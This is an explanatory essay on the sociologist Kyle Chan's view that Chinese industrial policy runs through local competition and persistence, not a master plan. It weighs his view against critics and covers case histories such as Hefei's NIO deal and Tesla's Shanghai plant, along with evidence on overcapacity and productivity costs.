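# Kyle Chan on how Chinese industrial policy works

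## Kyle Chan and the two simple accounts he disputes

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies how the Chinese state builds up industries such as electric vehicles, solar power and high-speed rail. He is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and writes High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industry and technology. China now leads the world in many manufacturing industries that American, European and Japanese firms once dominated, and people who study the country disagree about how much credit its government deserves. Chan disputes two common accounts. One holds that Beijing picks the industries of the future and follows a far-sighted plan to win them. The other holds that governments do this badly, and that China has grown in spite of its officials' efforts.

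### Career and evidence

Chan grew up in Los Angeles, the child of immigrants from Hong Kong. He studied at the University of Chicago and then the London School of Economics, according to Brookings' profile, *Kyle Chan*. The notes to a 2026 Sinica Podcast interview, *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows*, describe his shift from "Chicago School economics", the free-market tradition of his first university, to development and railways. India was part of the reason for this shift. In Brookings' *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he recalls volunteering in Delhi after college, working as a management consultant, and then returning to university to learn how China and India worked at a "systems level".

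Chan took his doctorate in sociology at Princeton, where he used China's high-speed rail programme as a case and spent two years in the field comparing how China and India build railways. *State Capacity and Institutional Structure* (2019), a conference paper that appears to come out of this fieldwork, argues that neither the form of government nor the level of spending fully explains why China builds faster. Chinese railway officials have the power to decide and also answer for the result. In India, many offices share that power and responsibility, and decisions stall. The state controls railways completely in both countries, so the industry Chan knows best first-hand is unusually top-down, and his later emphasis on local competition rests on other industries.

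After his doctorate, he stayed at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. He also held an adjunct post at the RAND Corporation, another policy research institute, during that time, according to the Phenomenal World page *Kyle Chan*. He joined Brookings in October 2025. He told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that he started High Capacity because public discussion of Chinese industrial policy was getting "oversimplified, if not outright distorted".

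His evidence is mostly case history. He gives his fullest statement in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Chan, 2025), delivered to a body that advises Congress. In it he explains how Chinese train makers learned from Siemens and Alstom, how Tesla and Apple trained Chinese suppliers, and how solar firms survived losing their European buyers. He also draws on his 2022 paper about state-owned firms, where he described "managed competition", a system in which the state makes firms compete but steps in to keep several capable rivals alive. In March 2026 he added an essay on China's Five-Year Plans since the 1980s, which set out national economic and social priorities. According to Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*, a reader's digest of the newsletter, the essay came with a public database of the plans and identified six long-running trends, including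 persistence.

He does not offer his own statistical estimates of what these policies achieved. This matters because a case history can show that state loans came before the factories and that the people involved thought the loans important, but not what the industry would have looked like without them. His choice of cases is also a concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kyle Chan*, a speaker's biography, describes a book in progress on how China came to dominate electric vehicles, solar, high-speed rail and consumer electronics. An author who starts with successful industries will find policies they had in common, but some unsuccessful ones may have had the same policies. Chan partly guards against this in his testimony, which covers state carmakers that produced very few cars and chip ventures that ended in bankruptcy and fraud. But he has to rely on economists for the size of the costs.

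### Industrial policy and the governments that make it

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up chosen industries, by subsidy, credit, land, procurement, trade barriers or other means. Some of the disagreement over China is about what the term covers. A paper on American policy from the Cato Institute, a free-market research institute, defines it more narrowly as support for particular domestic manufacturing firms or industries, under a government plan with specific, measurable commercial goals that the market would not meet alone. Under that definition, a city's offer of cheap land to any factory that will come might not count. The economics writer Noah Smith complains that people use the term too broadly. In *Updated thoughts on industrial policy* (2026), he points out that they apply it to tariffs, export promotion, subsidies and efforts to attract foreign factories, so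 when someone tells him industrial policy always fails, he cannot tell which of these they mean.

Chan uses the broad sense. His list of Chinese tools includes import barriers, state bank loans, joint ventures, the poaching of foreign engineers, industrial espionage and mining deals abroad. He considers the usual focus on subsidies one of the biggest misconceptions about the subject.

China's central government in Beijing sits above the provinces, and below these are cities and counties. "Local government" here means any level below the centre. The state also owns many large firms and owns or controls nearly all the banks. In 2015 Beijing issued Made in China 2025, the best-known national programme of recent years, which named ten advanced manufacturing sectors for support. Local officials decide much of what happens to such a programme once it is issued.

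### The case for a far-sighted plan

Serious writers seldom use the phrase "master plan", but some describe something close to one. *New Yorker: China races to own the industries of the future* (Axios, 2026) quotes the journalist Evan Osnos, who writes that "decades of state investment, industrial policy, and diplomatic planning are paying off". In *Testimony* (2025), given at the same hearing as Chan's, Liza Tobin told the commission that China had spent four decades building manufacturing capacity that no rival can match.

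Chan provides some of the best evidence for this view. He told the commission that China had succeeded or made significant progress in most of the Made in China 2025 sectors, including telecommunications equipment, industrial robots, high-speed rail and clean energy. In robotics, Chinese firms had taken more than half of the home market from foreign suppliers such as Fanuc and ABB. He also cited a United Nations projection that China will account for 45 percent of world industrial production by 2030. The government named ten sectors and most of them advanced within a decade, so it is reasonable to suspect that the plan contributed to their progress.

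The record looks more impressive by some measures than by others. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, also reviewed the programme in 2025 and found "consequential successes", including electric vehicles. But it concluded that China remained far from the self-sufficiency it had aimed for, and that most of the targeted industries were not at or near the world's technological frontier. An industry can make significant progress without reaching that frontier. Chan notes, for instance, that foreign firms still supplied more than 90 percent of the chips in Chinese cars.

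The timing also counts against the master-plan account. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, and a leading authority on Chinese industrial policy, divides that policy into stages in his *Testimony* (2025) to the same hearing. He places the first stage, "choosing sectors", between 2006 and 2015. China's fast growth began more than two decades before 2006. China had made earlier national efforts in particular industries, including cars and semiconductors, but a broad programme of choosing sectors cannot explain growth that came before it.

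### The case that the state fails

Critics of industrial policy start from the limits of what officials can know. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, argued that the facts needed to use resources well are scattered among millions of people and change from day to day. A supplier knows what a machine can do, and a buyer knows what price is too high. Market prices reflect this knowledge, while a ministry works from totals that are already out of date. The Cato paper gives an American example from the 1980s and 1990s, when Washington drew up lists of "critical technologies", backed the firms that then led the field, and failed to foresee how the internet would affect those firms.

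Critics also point to motives. Public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials and politicians as people with interests of their own, predicts that subsidies will flow to whoever is best placed to ask for them. Governments also find it hard to let a subsidised firm close once it employs thousands of people. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute applied these arguments to China in October 2025. He argues that industrial policy typically produces far more losers than winners, at great cost. He considers even electric cars a doubtful success, because China had almost 130 brands, analysts expected only 15 to 20 to survive, and state-owned carmakers refused to shrink. He allows that a few global champions might have been worth the price for a developing country that needed international standing. He finds that defence weak because nobody knows what China would have become without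 the policy, but this uncertainty is also a problem for his own argument.

The Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog, gave a historical version of this argument. It observed that heavy state control had worked badly from the 1950s through the 1970s, and that growth surged only after the government loosened control in the early 1980s. This is a strong case against command planning, but it is much less relevant to subsidies after 2006, which went to firms already competing in markets.

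Smith was once close to this camp. In January 2023, he wrote in *China's industrial policy has mostly been a flop* that China had set out to take the technological lead from the United States and its allies, but that despite unprecedented money and manpower "this just hasn't happened". In *Bad and good arguments for industrial policy*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2024, he allowed that subsidies like China's might speed up innovation, but warned against declaring victory early. By June 2025, in *China's industrial policy has an unprofitability problem*, he was calling China's competitive success in one manufacturing industry after another "nothing short of spectacular". He complained in the same essay that the government was paying too many firms to make the same things, which drove down prices and profits. In April 2026 he still saw big flaws, above all bad bank debts, and advised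 waiting a few years before calling the experiment a success. He now objects to what the success costs and questions whether it can last.

### Chan's position

Chan argues that Beijing mostly signals what it wants by publishing goals and sometimes long wish lists, while local governments and firms do much of the work of funding projects, recruiting companies and devising strategy. They experiment and compete, and he thinks this competition explains any successes, in contrast to China's earlier failure at top-down planning. The competition also produces what he described to The Wire China as "a tremendous amount of waste", some of it caused by local officials who know little about the industries they back. Beijing tolerates the failures for the sake of progress across a whole sector, an approach he likens to an investor's portfolio. He sees persistence as more important than foresight, because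 the state keeps paying for a technology through years when it makes no commercial sense. Batteries, phones, cars and drones also share firms, parts and skills, so strength in one industry makes the next easier to build.

*Industrial Policy Without Illusions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, also takes a middle position. It describes China's success in electric vehicles as neither inevitable nor the product of a single master plan.

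Chan's account partly answers Hayek, though he does not put it that way. A state that funds many attempts does not need to know in advance which one will work, but it must stop funding the ones that fail. The critics' point about weak firms still fully applies there.

### The *New York Times* essay

Chan took a different tone in May 2025, when the *New York Times* published his essay *In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant*. He suggested that a Chinese century "may already have dawned" and listed a dozen industries in which China led world production. He mainly criticised American policy, especially tariffs and cuts to research, but he also credited Beijing with a "state-driven economic playbook that has worked so well" and a "Manhattan Project-style focus" on high technology. He acknowledged China's property slump, shrinking work force and ageing population, but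 added that sceptics had been predicting the country's fall for years and had been wrong each time.

Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica Podcast, replied the same day. He admired the piece, guessed that Chan had not chosen the headline, and cautioned against overstating "the coherence or inevitability of China's rise". Chan answered that he wished he could have included many of Kuo's points. Kuo also wrote that Chan saw in China "a highly coordinated techno-industrial machine", which is close to the picture Chan says he is trying to correct. Kuo was a sympathetic and well-informed reader, so the essay probably encouraged that impression.

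In a 2026 interview with Pranav Manie, *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics*, Chan expected companies such as the carmaker BYD to do "very, very well", but not to take 90 percent of the global car industry "any time in our lifetimes, perhaps". He said that drivers are loyal to brands and to their own countries' carmakers, and that Chinese suppliers increasingly work with foreign firms. He described an earlier newsletter piece to the same effect as a "kind of provocative" reply to people who thought Chinese electric cars would swamp every market. He also said the industry's rise was in reality a bet, though it can look in hindsight like a "genius-level master plan".

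The two forecasts are compatible, since China could make 45 percent of the world's manufactured goods and still make far less than 90 percent of its cars. Rejecting the 90 percent figure commits him to very little, because even a Chinese share of half the car market would fit his remark.

The difference in tone does not look like a change of mind either. Three months before the essay, Chan told the commission that Chinese trial and error was "frequently wasteful and inefficient". Within weeks of the essay, he also complained about waste and about the top-down picture in the Wire China interview. He seems to have been arguing with Americans who underrated China in one place and with admirers who thought it unstoppable in another. The testimony and the long interviews are more detailed and less polemical, and they are a fairer basis for judging his views.

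His statements about control are harder to reconcile. In the *Times* essay, he writes that the Chinese system can "redirect resources at will". In the interview with Manie, he says the central government urges local governments to invest in priority industries while warning them not to overdo it, and capacity keeps growing. A government that could redirect resources at will would not have to keep repeating the warning. Perhaps he means that Beijing can start things quickly, such as a new push into chips, but has much more trouble stopping them. That would fit his case histories better than the essay's wording does.

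## Who steers: national plans, local governments and their tools

### From a national plan to a local factory

A Chinese industrial priority often starts as a phrase that the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, put in a Five-Year Plan or a programme for a single sector. Ministries then issue narrower directives, and local governments write their own plans. China has 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (mostly cities) below them and 2,853 counties, so one national priority can produce hundreds of local versions. The wording makes the process hard to follow. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, complain that officials obscure national schemes with slogans such as "bridging short boards" and that many schemes refer to others or extend older ones.

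Most central directives let local governments decide whether and when to take part, according to Luo, Wang and Yang's *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025). But local officials have career reasons to join in. The Party's Organization Department oversees appointments and promotions at every level. A large new factory can add to investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, which Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* lists among the results on which superiors judge local officials.

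Local governments therefore try to attract firms. When Zhengzhou wanted Foxconn, Apple's Taiwanese manufacturer, to build an iPhone factory there, the city offered tax breaks, loans, help with building the factory and workers' housing, and help with recruiting and training workers.

Policy ideas also come from local governments. When a city tries something new, Beijing can veto it, encourage other places to test it, or turn it into national policy. In the late 1990s, local governments backed new carmakers such as Geely and Chery. The central government at first regarded these companies as "unauthorized", but Chan describes how it gradually came to support them. In *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, Lu and Ma trace the electric car industry's history from the 1990s. They emphasise alliances between local governments and private investors, and dispute the common view that the boom was mainly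 the central government's doing.

### What Chan finds in the Five-Year Plans

For his March 2026 essay, *China's technology long game*, Chan read the five-year plans back to the 6th (1981 to 1985). Under Mao Zedong, planners had set hard output targets for goods such as steel in a command economy. The 6th plan added social goals to the economic ones. With the 11th (2006 to 2010), the government changed its word for "plan" from *jihua* to *guihua* and added the term "outline", which Chan interprets as a move from command to guidance. The plans still contain some hard numerical targets, but he now considers them "high-level signaling mechanisms" that help local governments and private firms align with national priorities.

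The list of favoured technologies has changed much less. A national science plan of 1978 already included semiconductors, computers, solar and wind power, passenger aircraft and biotechnology, and many of its targets have remained central since. Planners changed the entry for cars to "new-type fuel vehicles" in the 11th five-year plan and later to "new energy vehicles", and they first included artificial intelligence in the 13th (2016 to 2020).

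The reasons for pursuing these technologies changed too. Early planners wanted to import and absorb foreign technology. From 2006, under Hu Jintao, leaders wanted Chinese firms to create and own it. After the first Trump administration nearly crippled the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE in 2018 and 2019, protection against foreign pressure became a central aim.

Chan concludes that China had a sustained focus on "obviously critical technologies", not a "hundred-year master plan". Japan and South Korea had targeted many of the same technologies, so choosing them took little foresight. He thinks persistence matters partly because private firms are less likely to make long-term investments if they expect government support to disappear. *Third Plenum Industrial Policy*, written after a major Party meeting in July 2024, contrasts China with the United States, where a new administration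 may abandon its predecessor's programmes.

The plans are good evidence that there was no detailed blueprint, but they do not show that persistence caused the successes. Semiconductors and solar power were both on the 1978 list, but China still trails the leaders in advanced chips. Some categories are also so broad that they can easily stay in the plans while their contents change. "Biotech" meant mostly agricultural biotechnology in the early plans and now means mostly drugs, genomics and biomanufacturing.

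Part of Chan's evidence is a count of how often words such as "innovation" appear in each plan. The count shows what leaders chose to emphasise, but it does not measure money or effort, so a technology mentioned only once could still receive enormous loans.

### Tools beyond subsidies

The broadest survey of what governments offer is *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu (2025). They used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. They counted about 770,000 as industrial policy because these documents contained specific measures, favoured particular industries or activities, and aimed at long-term change in the economy. Language models sometimes produce false answers, so the researchers had them quote the passages behind their answers, checked that the passages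 existed, and combined several models' answers for the most important tasks.

Subsidies were the most common tool, but they appeared in only 41 percent of the documents. Rules on market access and other regulation appeared in 35 percent, support for research and new technology in 24 percent, and labour policies such as training in 22 percent. City governments used subsidies in 48 percent of their documents, while the central government used them in 25 percent and relied more on regulation. A city that had just begun to target an industry tended to use subsidies, cheap land and government purchases to get firms started, then put more into research, skills and clusters of suppliers as the industry grew.

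A total for subsidies would miss much of the support governments gave electric cars. Governments subsidised buyers, but they also bought electric buses and taxis and supported charging stations. Beijing and Shanghai restricted driving by licence plate to reduce pollution and congestion, and gave electric cars valuable exemptions. Such exemptions create demand at little direct cost to the budget. More recent tools include vouchers for computing power, which Chan discussed in an interview with the newsletter AI Proem.

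### Hefei buys into a carmaker

Governments can also become shareholders through guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries and try to draw in other investors. Chan's 2024 essay mentions these funds only as one of China's newer tools. He complained to The Wire China about "amateur hour" in local government investment, but his example was badly planned data centres.

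The best-known local investor is Hefei, the capital of the inland province of Anhui. It invested through a city-owned construction company that had become an industrial investment fund. In its most famous deal, which Zhang describes in *Chinese Industrial Policy*, Hefei put $1 billion into the electric carmaker NIO in 2020, when NIO was short of cash. In return, NIO agreed to move its entire operation from Shanghai to Hefei. NIO's New York-listed shares rose tenfold over the next 12 months.

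A stake that rose and fell with the share price would have been worth about $10 billion on paper by then. The city promised to reinvest its returns in the electric car industry, and in April 2021 it opened an industrial park with NIO. NIO's chief executive, Li Bin, said in China Daily's *Anhui leverages new philosophy to succeed* (2022) that having suppliers nearby saved the company as much as 5,000 yuan per car.

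Hefei wanted the factory and its suppliers as well as the shares, so the return is hard to calculate even for the city. The return for China as a whole is harder to calculate, because NIO moved from Shanghai and at least some of Hefei's gain was Shanghai's loss. The rescue looks better for the country if NIO would otherwise have failed and no private investor would have saved it.

The city had already invested in the screen maker BOE in 2008, a move many people credit with attracting home appliance makers. It also put money into plasma screens, which failed. In an online discussion that Zhang translated, the economist Shen Ling pointed out that there was little record of what that failure had cost. Tang Jie, a former vice mayor of Shenzhen, objected to the whole approach. Even if one success in ten made up for the losses, he said, taxpayers could still ask whether officials had been acting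 for the firms they backed. His objection applies to Chan's comparison of Beijing's approach with an investor's portfolio. An investor can justify the failures by showing that the whole portfolio made money, but nobody can do that for Hefei without knowing what its failures cost.

Other cities have still tried to learn from Hefei. Officials from Luoyang, in a neighbouring province, visited and wrote a report on its methods, and Pekingnology published a translation in *Local Govt as Venture Capital*. Copying is difficult because hundreds of cities want the same few companies. A Chinese venture capitalist quoted in KrASIA's *Hefei's CXMT jackpot fuels China local governments' tech bets* expected a typical city to attract only "second-tier projects".

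In the RAND report *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) find serious weaknesses in local guidance funds generally, including corruption, short time horizons and rules that restrict where the money can go. They doubt that closer supervision from Beijing will fix these problems, because the incentives that cause them are part of how the funds work.

### Market access for technology: Tesla in Shanghai

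China has also used access to its market to obtain technology that its own firms lacked. Foreign firms may sell in China if they produce there and share know-how with Chinese partners or suppliers, a bargain known as "market access in exchange for technology". Chan explains in a newsletter article, *How China uses foreign firms to turbocharge its industry*, that the aim is to build up domestic suppliers and eventually Chinese companies that can compete abroad.

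In 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed to build a plant in Shanghai. Li Qiang, now China's premier, led the city as party secretary at the time. The city pressed Tesla to work with Chinese suppliers. One of them, LK Group, worked with Tesla and its own Italian subsidiary on the "giga press", a huge casting machine that makes large aluminium car parts faster and more cheaply. Chinese carmakers soon adopted similar machines, some of them from LK. By 2022, more than 95 percent of the plant's supply chain was local, according to a Tesla executive. The plant has also trained many Chinese managers, engineers and technicians, who can take what they learned to other employers.

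Chan calls this a "Faustian bargain", in which foreign firms earn profits now and help create their future competitors. General Motors and Volkswagen made billions of dollars in China before domestic rivals began to displace them. Firms accept partly because the profits come before the competition. A company that refuses may also lose the market to a foreign competitor that accepts, so a deal can make sense for each company even if it eventually harms all of them.

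Chan wants other countries to try the same approach on Chinese firms. He recommended to the commission that the United States trade access to its market for battery and electric car technology. He told The Wire China that the outcome would depend on the jobs created, how much of the supply chain moved, and the terms for sharing technology.

Many countries would be in a weaker position than China was. The host needs a market too important for foreign firms to give up, and ggd.world's *Size Matters* attributes China's bargaining power to its large and growing market. The host also needs scientists, engineers and suppliers who can build on what foreign firms show them, or it may end up with little more than an assembly plant. The other side may also refuse to share its technology. China's Ministry of Commerce has already told Chinese carmakers to keep their core electric vehicle technology at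 home.

### Managed competition

When many localities back rival firms, an industry can end up with price wars and too much investment. Beijing responds with what Chan, in a 2022 article on construction firms, called "managed competition." The state owns the competing firms in that industry, so it can make them compete for work and also decide how many survive.

In his testimony, Chan applied the term to Chinese industry more widely. He said that officials try to restrain "vicious competition" and keep "a balanced cohort of industry players". His account is less convincing where the state does not own the firms. Beijing could merge its state-owned train makers into one company, but it cannot simply merge private carmakers, and a city government may be determined to keep a struggling carmaker open.

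Officials have some ways to influence what private companies invest in. DiPippo and colleagues describe small state stakes called "golden shares", Party organisations inside firms, and official lists of favoured companies such as the "Little Giants". It is less clear that these tools help Beijing close a company that a local government wants to save.

### Is Beijing taking back control?

Chan's account depends on local governments having real choices, but there is good evidence that they now have fewer. DiPippo and colleagues at RAND argue that under Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012, industrial policy has become "more centralized, security-linked, finance-driven". Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets have tightened. Beijing now relies more on mandates, which pass much of the cost to firms and other institutions.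 The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" on key technologies, including chips. The RAND researchers warn that centralisation may suppress the local experiments behind China's earlier gains.

Fang and colleagues found that the central government issued only 13 percent of industrial policy documents, while provinces issued 45 percent and cities 39 percent. These figures seem to support Chan, but a city may only be repeating what its superiors want, so the researchers also compared the industries that each level of government targeted.

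Cities tended to choose industries in which they were already strong, but they also followed the choices of higher governments, especially their own province. They followed more closely if they were poorer or in a province with many cities, where more officials compete for promotion. City leaders who shared a hometown, college or former workplace with their superiors followed less closely. Cities were more independent in choosing tools. They were usually the first to adopt new ones, such as industrial funds and support for clusters, and the central government was usually the last.

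This division of labour is close to the one Chan describes, but it has shifted since 2013. Fang and colleagues found that before then, there was little relationship between the industries Beijing targeted and those that cities chose, once they had allowed for the provinces' choices. Afterwards the relationship was clearly positive. In the abstract of a later version, they call 2013 "a turning point for policy recentralization". They rightly present their results as descriptive, since a city and a ministry may both choose batteries because the industry looks promising, without either following the other.

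Luo and colleagues found a change at the same date when they traced 115,679 distinct policies from every field of government between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies that local governments carried out, 82 percent had started locally, and about three-quarters of those spread without explicit action by the centre. After 2013, however, the share of top-down policies rose by 40 percent. Officials had previously won promotion by pioneering new policies, but now those most active in carrying out central policies did better. The researchers also found that top-down industrial policies suited local conditions less well and did less for industrial growth.

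Chan can accept much of this. He told the commission that the central government takes the lead in some cases, and his essay on the plans covers the turn towards security. Local deals have also continued, including the one that brought Tesla to Shanghai in 2018 and Hefei's rescue of NIO in 2020. The 15th plan makes a "unified national market" a core objective, partly to curb local subsidy races, so those races evidently continue.

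The change in promotions is a more serious problem for Chan's account. If officials advance by carrying out central policy, they start to treat signals from Beijing as instructions and have less reason to try anything Beijing has not requested. Pilot programmes are still common, and Fang and colleagues found that 21 percent of industrial policy documents encouraged them, but only 2 percent explicitly mentioned an allowance for mistakes. Some of Chan's clearest examples of local initiative, including Geely, Chery and the early solar firms, come from the 1990s and 2000s. His account probably describes that period better than the present one.

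The competition that Chan credits for China's successes also has a drawback. Luo and colleagues found that officials competing for the same promotion were reluctant to adopt one another's policies, because doing so could make a rival look good. Rivals often ran similar places, so a policy that worked in one city could fail to reach the cities it suited best. Centralisation reduced this problem, since nobody had to give a rival credit for a policy from Beijing. By the researchers' rough calculation, though, China lost more from centralised policies that fitted local conditions badly than it gained from policies spreading more easily.

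## Overcapacity and price wars: what the system costs

Competition among local governments leaves China with overcapacity, meaning factory capacity well above what firms can sell at prices that cover their costs. Chinese officials once used the word "overcapacity" themselves. Chan told Manie that they switched to "involution" (*neijuan*) after the European Union and the United States began complaining about it. Involution means competition so intense that firms cut prices and expand while few of them profit.

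### How sensible choices add up to a glut

Local officials want a plant in their area, partly because it helps them win promotion. Firms, in Chan's account, often pursue volume before profit. An electric carmaker may accept losses now to have enough capacity when the market grows. It may also take bigger risks if it hopes that what Chan calls "your friendly local government" will rescue it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten provinces each build enough car factories to supply 15 percent of national demand. That is a modest aim for a large province, and any of them could achieve it if a few others failed. But together they have built capacity for 150 percent of demand. If they sell only at home, the average factory can run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. Loan payments stay the same whether a factory is busy or idle, so each firm cuts its prices to take orders from the others,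 even if the new prices don't cover the cost of the factory. A province cannot solve this alone, because if it dropped out, capacity would still be 135 percent of demand and it would have no car factories.

Chan told The Wire China that the problem is "absolutely endemic" to China's approach. Firms in solar, batteries, wind power and electric cars have often had thin margins or none, which leaves them little to spend on research. This complicates his wider argument, which credits competition with making Chinese firms better. He describes Beijing as having its foot on the accelerator and the brake at once, and in 2026 he thought the bias was still towards more capacity.

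### Margins, losses and idle plants

The profit margin of China's car industry, including petrol cars, was 4.3 percent in 2024, 4.1 percent in 2025 and 3.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026. In September 2026 it fell to 1.4 percent, the lowest monthly margin on record. These figures come from Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association, in Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026).

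Revenue per vehicle rose 5.8 percent in those nine months, but costs per vehicle rose 7 percent, so falling prices do not fully explain this year's decline. Cui also blamed weak demand, though he still considers price wars the root cause. The price wars may explain why carmakers could not pass their higher costs on to buyers.

China's electric car factories can make far more cars than they do. In March 2025 Su Bo, a former vice-minister of industry, said that China could already build more than 20 million electric cars a year. It had built 12.9 million in 2024, according to *China's overcapacity*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, so the factories were running at less than 65 percent of capacity. Chinese manufacturing as a whole ran at about 76 percent in late 2024, only slightly below the European Union's 78 percent, according to World Commerce Review's *Innovation competition*. But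 factories in some of the industries that governments favour ran far below that average.

Solar manufacturers are in worse shape than carmakers. Six of the largest lost nearly 25 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, Lu (2026) reported in *Six solar giants lose 25 billion yuan in three quarters* (in Chinese). The industry association expected factories making polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, to run at about 35 percent of capacity in October. In *Main solar supply chain loses over 30 billion yuan* (in Chinese), Wei (2026) found that 19 of 22 listed companies in the main stages of production had lost money. One of them, Longi, had done so for 12 quarters in a row. At the end of October, there was enough unsold polysilicon to meet more than six months of demand.

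The losses began in late 2023, after three years of rapid factory building, so the recent slump in sales explains only some of them. China installed 54 percent less new solar power in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when installations had been unusually high.

### What economists have measured

Buyers gain from cheap cars and panels, so low profits don't prove waste. Economists also ask whether state support makes firms more productive, that is, whether they get more output from the same labour and capital. The evidence Branstetter and Li review in *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* is mostly discouraging. Their study with Ren of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018 found that less productive firms tended to receive more subsidies, and that the subsidies appeared to slow the firms' later productivity growth. Even subsidies labelled as support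 for research or better equipment did not help productivity.

Branstetter and Li also compared listed firms that Made in China 2025 targeted with others. The targeted firms seem to have received more innovation subsidies, and they spent a larger share of their revenue on research. There was little statistical evidence that they became more productive or profitable, or that they obtained more patents. Other studies in the review suggest why innovation subsidies might be misdirected. Firms with political connections received more of them, and some companies relabelled ordinary expenses as research to qualify.

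These results have limits. A city may subsidise a firm because it expects trouble there, which would make the subsidy look harmful even if it helped. The listed-firm study ends in 2018, before much of the boom in electric cars, and leaves out unlisted start-ups. The evidence on small firms is mixed. National data suggest that Innofund, a programme for young technology companies, chose productive firms and made them more productive, but a study using the programme's internal records from a Beijing technology district found no effect on patents, survival or venture funding.

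*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that support for favoured sectors costs about 4 percent of GDP a year. The estimate adds up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, using listed firms' accounts and the land registry.

They then used an economic model to estimate misallocation, which occurs when capital, labour or land could be used more productively elsewhere. A subsidised carmaker, for example, may keep hiring workers who would produce more in other jobs. Subsidies tended to cause overproduction, while trade and regulatory barriers restricted production. Together, the policies lowered productivity across the economy by about 1.2 percent.

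The two figures shouldn't be added together, because much of the 4 percent is a transfer from the state to firms, so somebody in China still has the money, while the 1.2 percent is output that China never produces. Output is 1.2 percent lower than it would otherwise be, but growth doesn't fall by 1.2 percentage points every year. The loss is large, but an economy can bear it for a long time.

The estimate depends on the model, and a calculation of misallocation can miss some of a policy's benefits, such as know-how that spreads to other firms or a technology that becomes productive ten years later. Judged on productivity alone, the policies were worthwhile only if such gains exceeded about 1.2 percent of output. The IMF economists recommend that China scale back its support and disclose more about it.

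Research on local policies relates more directly to Chan's mechanism. Fang and colleagues found that when cities copied policies from elsewhere, their firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to Stanford SCCEI. This suggests that much of the damage comes from duplication, as one would expect from Chan's account.

### Why the glut keeps coming back

Some critics think that the political system will keep producing overcapacity whatever Beijing says. Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, a commentary published by RAND, blames rivalry among local leaders. Under Xi Jinping, officials who make only a half-hearted effort to build the industries he favours can even face a corruption investigation. In September 2023 Xi called for "new quality productive forces", his phrase for advanced industry, and officials rushed to build them. Within two years China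 had more than 60 makers of humanoid robots, and Xi was scolding officials for investing too much.

Xie also notes that Anhui, an agricultural province, imported as much chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2025 as Jiangsu, a manufacturing centre. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Hefei, a city in Anhui, has long invested in electronics.

Local governments also have a financial reason to favor manufacturing. They rely heavily on value-added tax, paid mostly by manufacturers, according to the Lowy Institute's *Too much of a good thing*. Because this is not a tax on profits, a factory can bring in revenue for the government while earning nothing for its owners. Until 2021, investment in real estate and infrastructure had grown faster than investment in manufacturing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When property crashed and investment in it fell, officials needed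 another source of growth, which made factories even more important.

Chan is more hopeful than Xie that better policy could help. He suggests that Beijing stop every local government from starting an electric car factory and set minimum technical standards for projects. Xie expects any relief to be brief, but does not conclude that the system fails. The companies that survive have learned to expand quickly and operate on tiny margins, and China now makes 80 percent of the world's solar products and 76 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. This success gives Beijing little reason to change how it governs the economy.

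### Lu Feng's case for more industry

The Chinese scholar Lu Feng thinks China needs more industry. Chan, who has interviewed him, told Manie that Lu wants China to keep its older, simpler manufacturing while it moves into advanced products. Other Chinese economists would give up some of these industries, because wages are rising and the factories pollute. But the steel and aluminium industries supply carmakers and shipbuilders. A broad industrial base also gives China leverage over other countries. When Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 percent in 2025, American buyers could not easily find replacements.

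This is a good argument for keeping many industries, but a much weaker one for duplicating factories within each. China could keep a large solar industry with far fewer polysilicon plants. Some spare capacity is useful in an emergency, but it is hard to see why an industry would need almost two-thirds of its capacity idle.

Powell offers a different defence in *China's Industrial Transition*, describing overcapacity as a temporary overlap in which older factories keep running while newer and better ones open. This may fit some industries, but it fits solar badly because much of the surplus comes from factories built since 2020.

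### Is this like an investment bubble?

Chan compares the excess to a bubble in a market economy, where excited investors pile into companies that make little profit but might be good long-term bets. During the boom, officials who all want an electric car factory do behave much like investors who all wanted internet shares in 1999. The comparison is weaker for the bust that follows a bubble.

Private investors bear some of the losses. Shares in Jinko Solar fell 68 percent between the end of 2022 and early November 2026. But taxpayers, state banks and suppliers also carry some of the risk. Hou, in *Will China's Electric Vehicle Industry Face Its Own Evergrande Moment?*, reports that large carmakers such as BYD have used "quasi-bills", in effect IOUs, to shift financial strain onto their suppliers. Unlike people who buy shares in a start-up, small suppliers may have had little choice about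 taking this risk.

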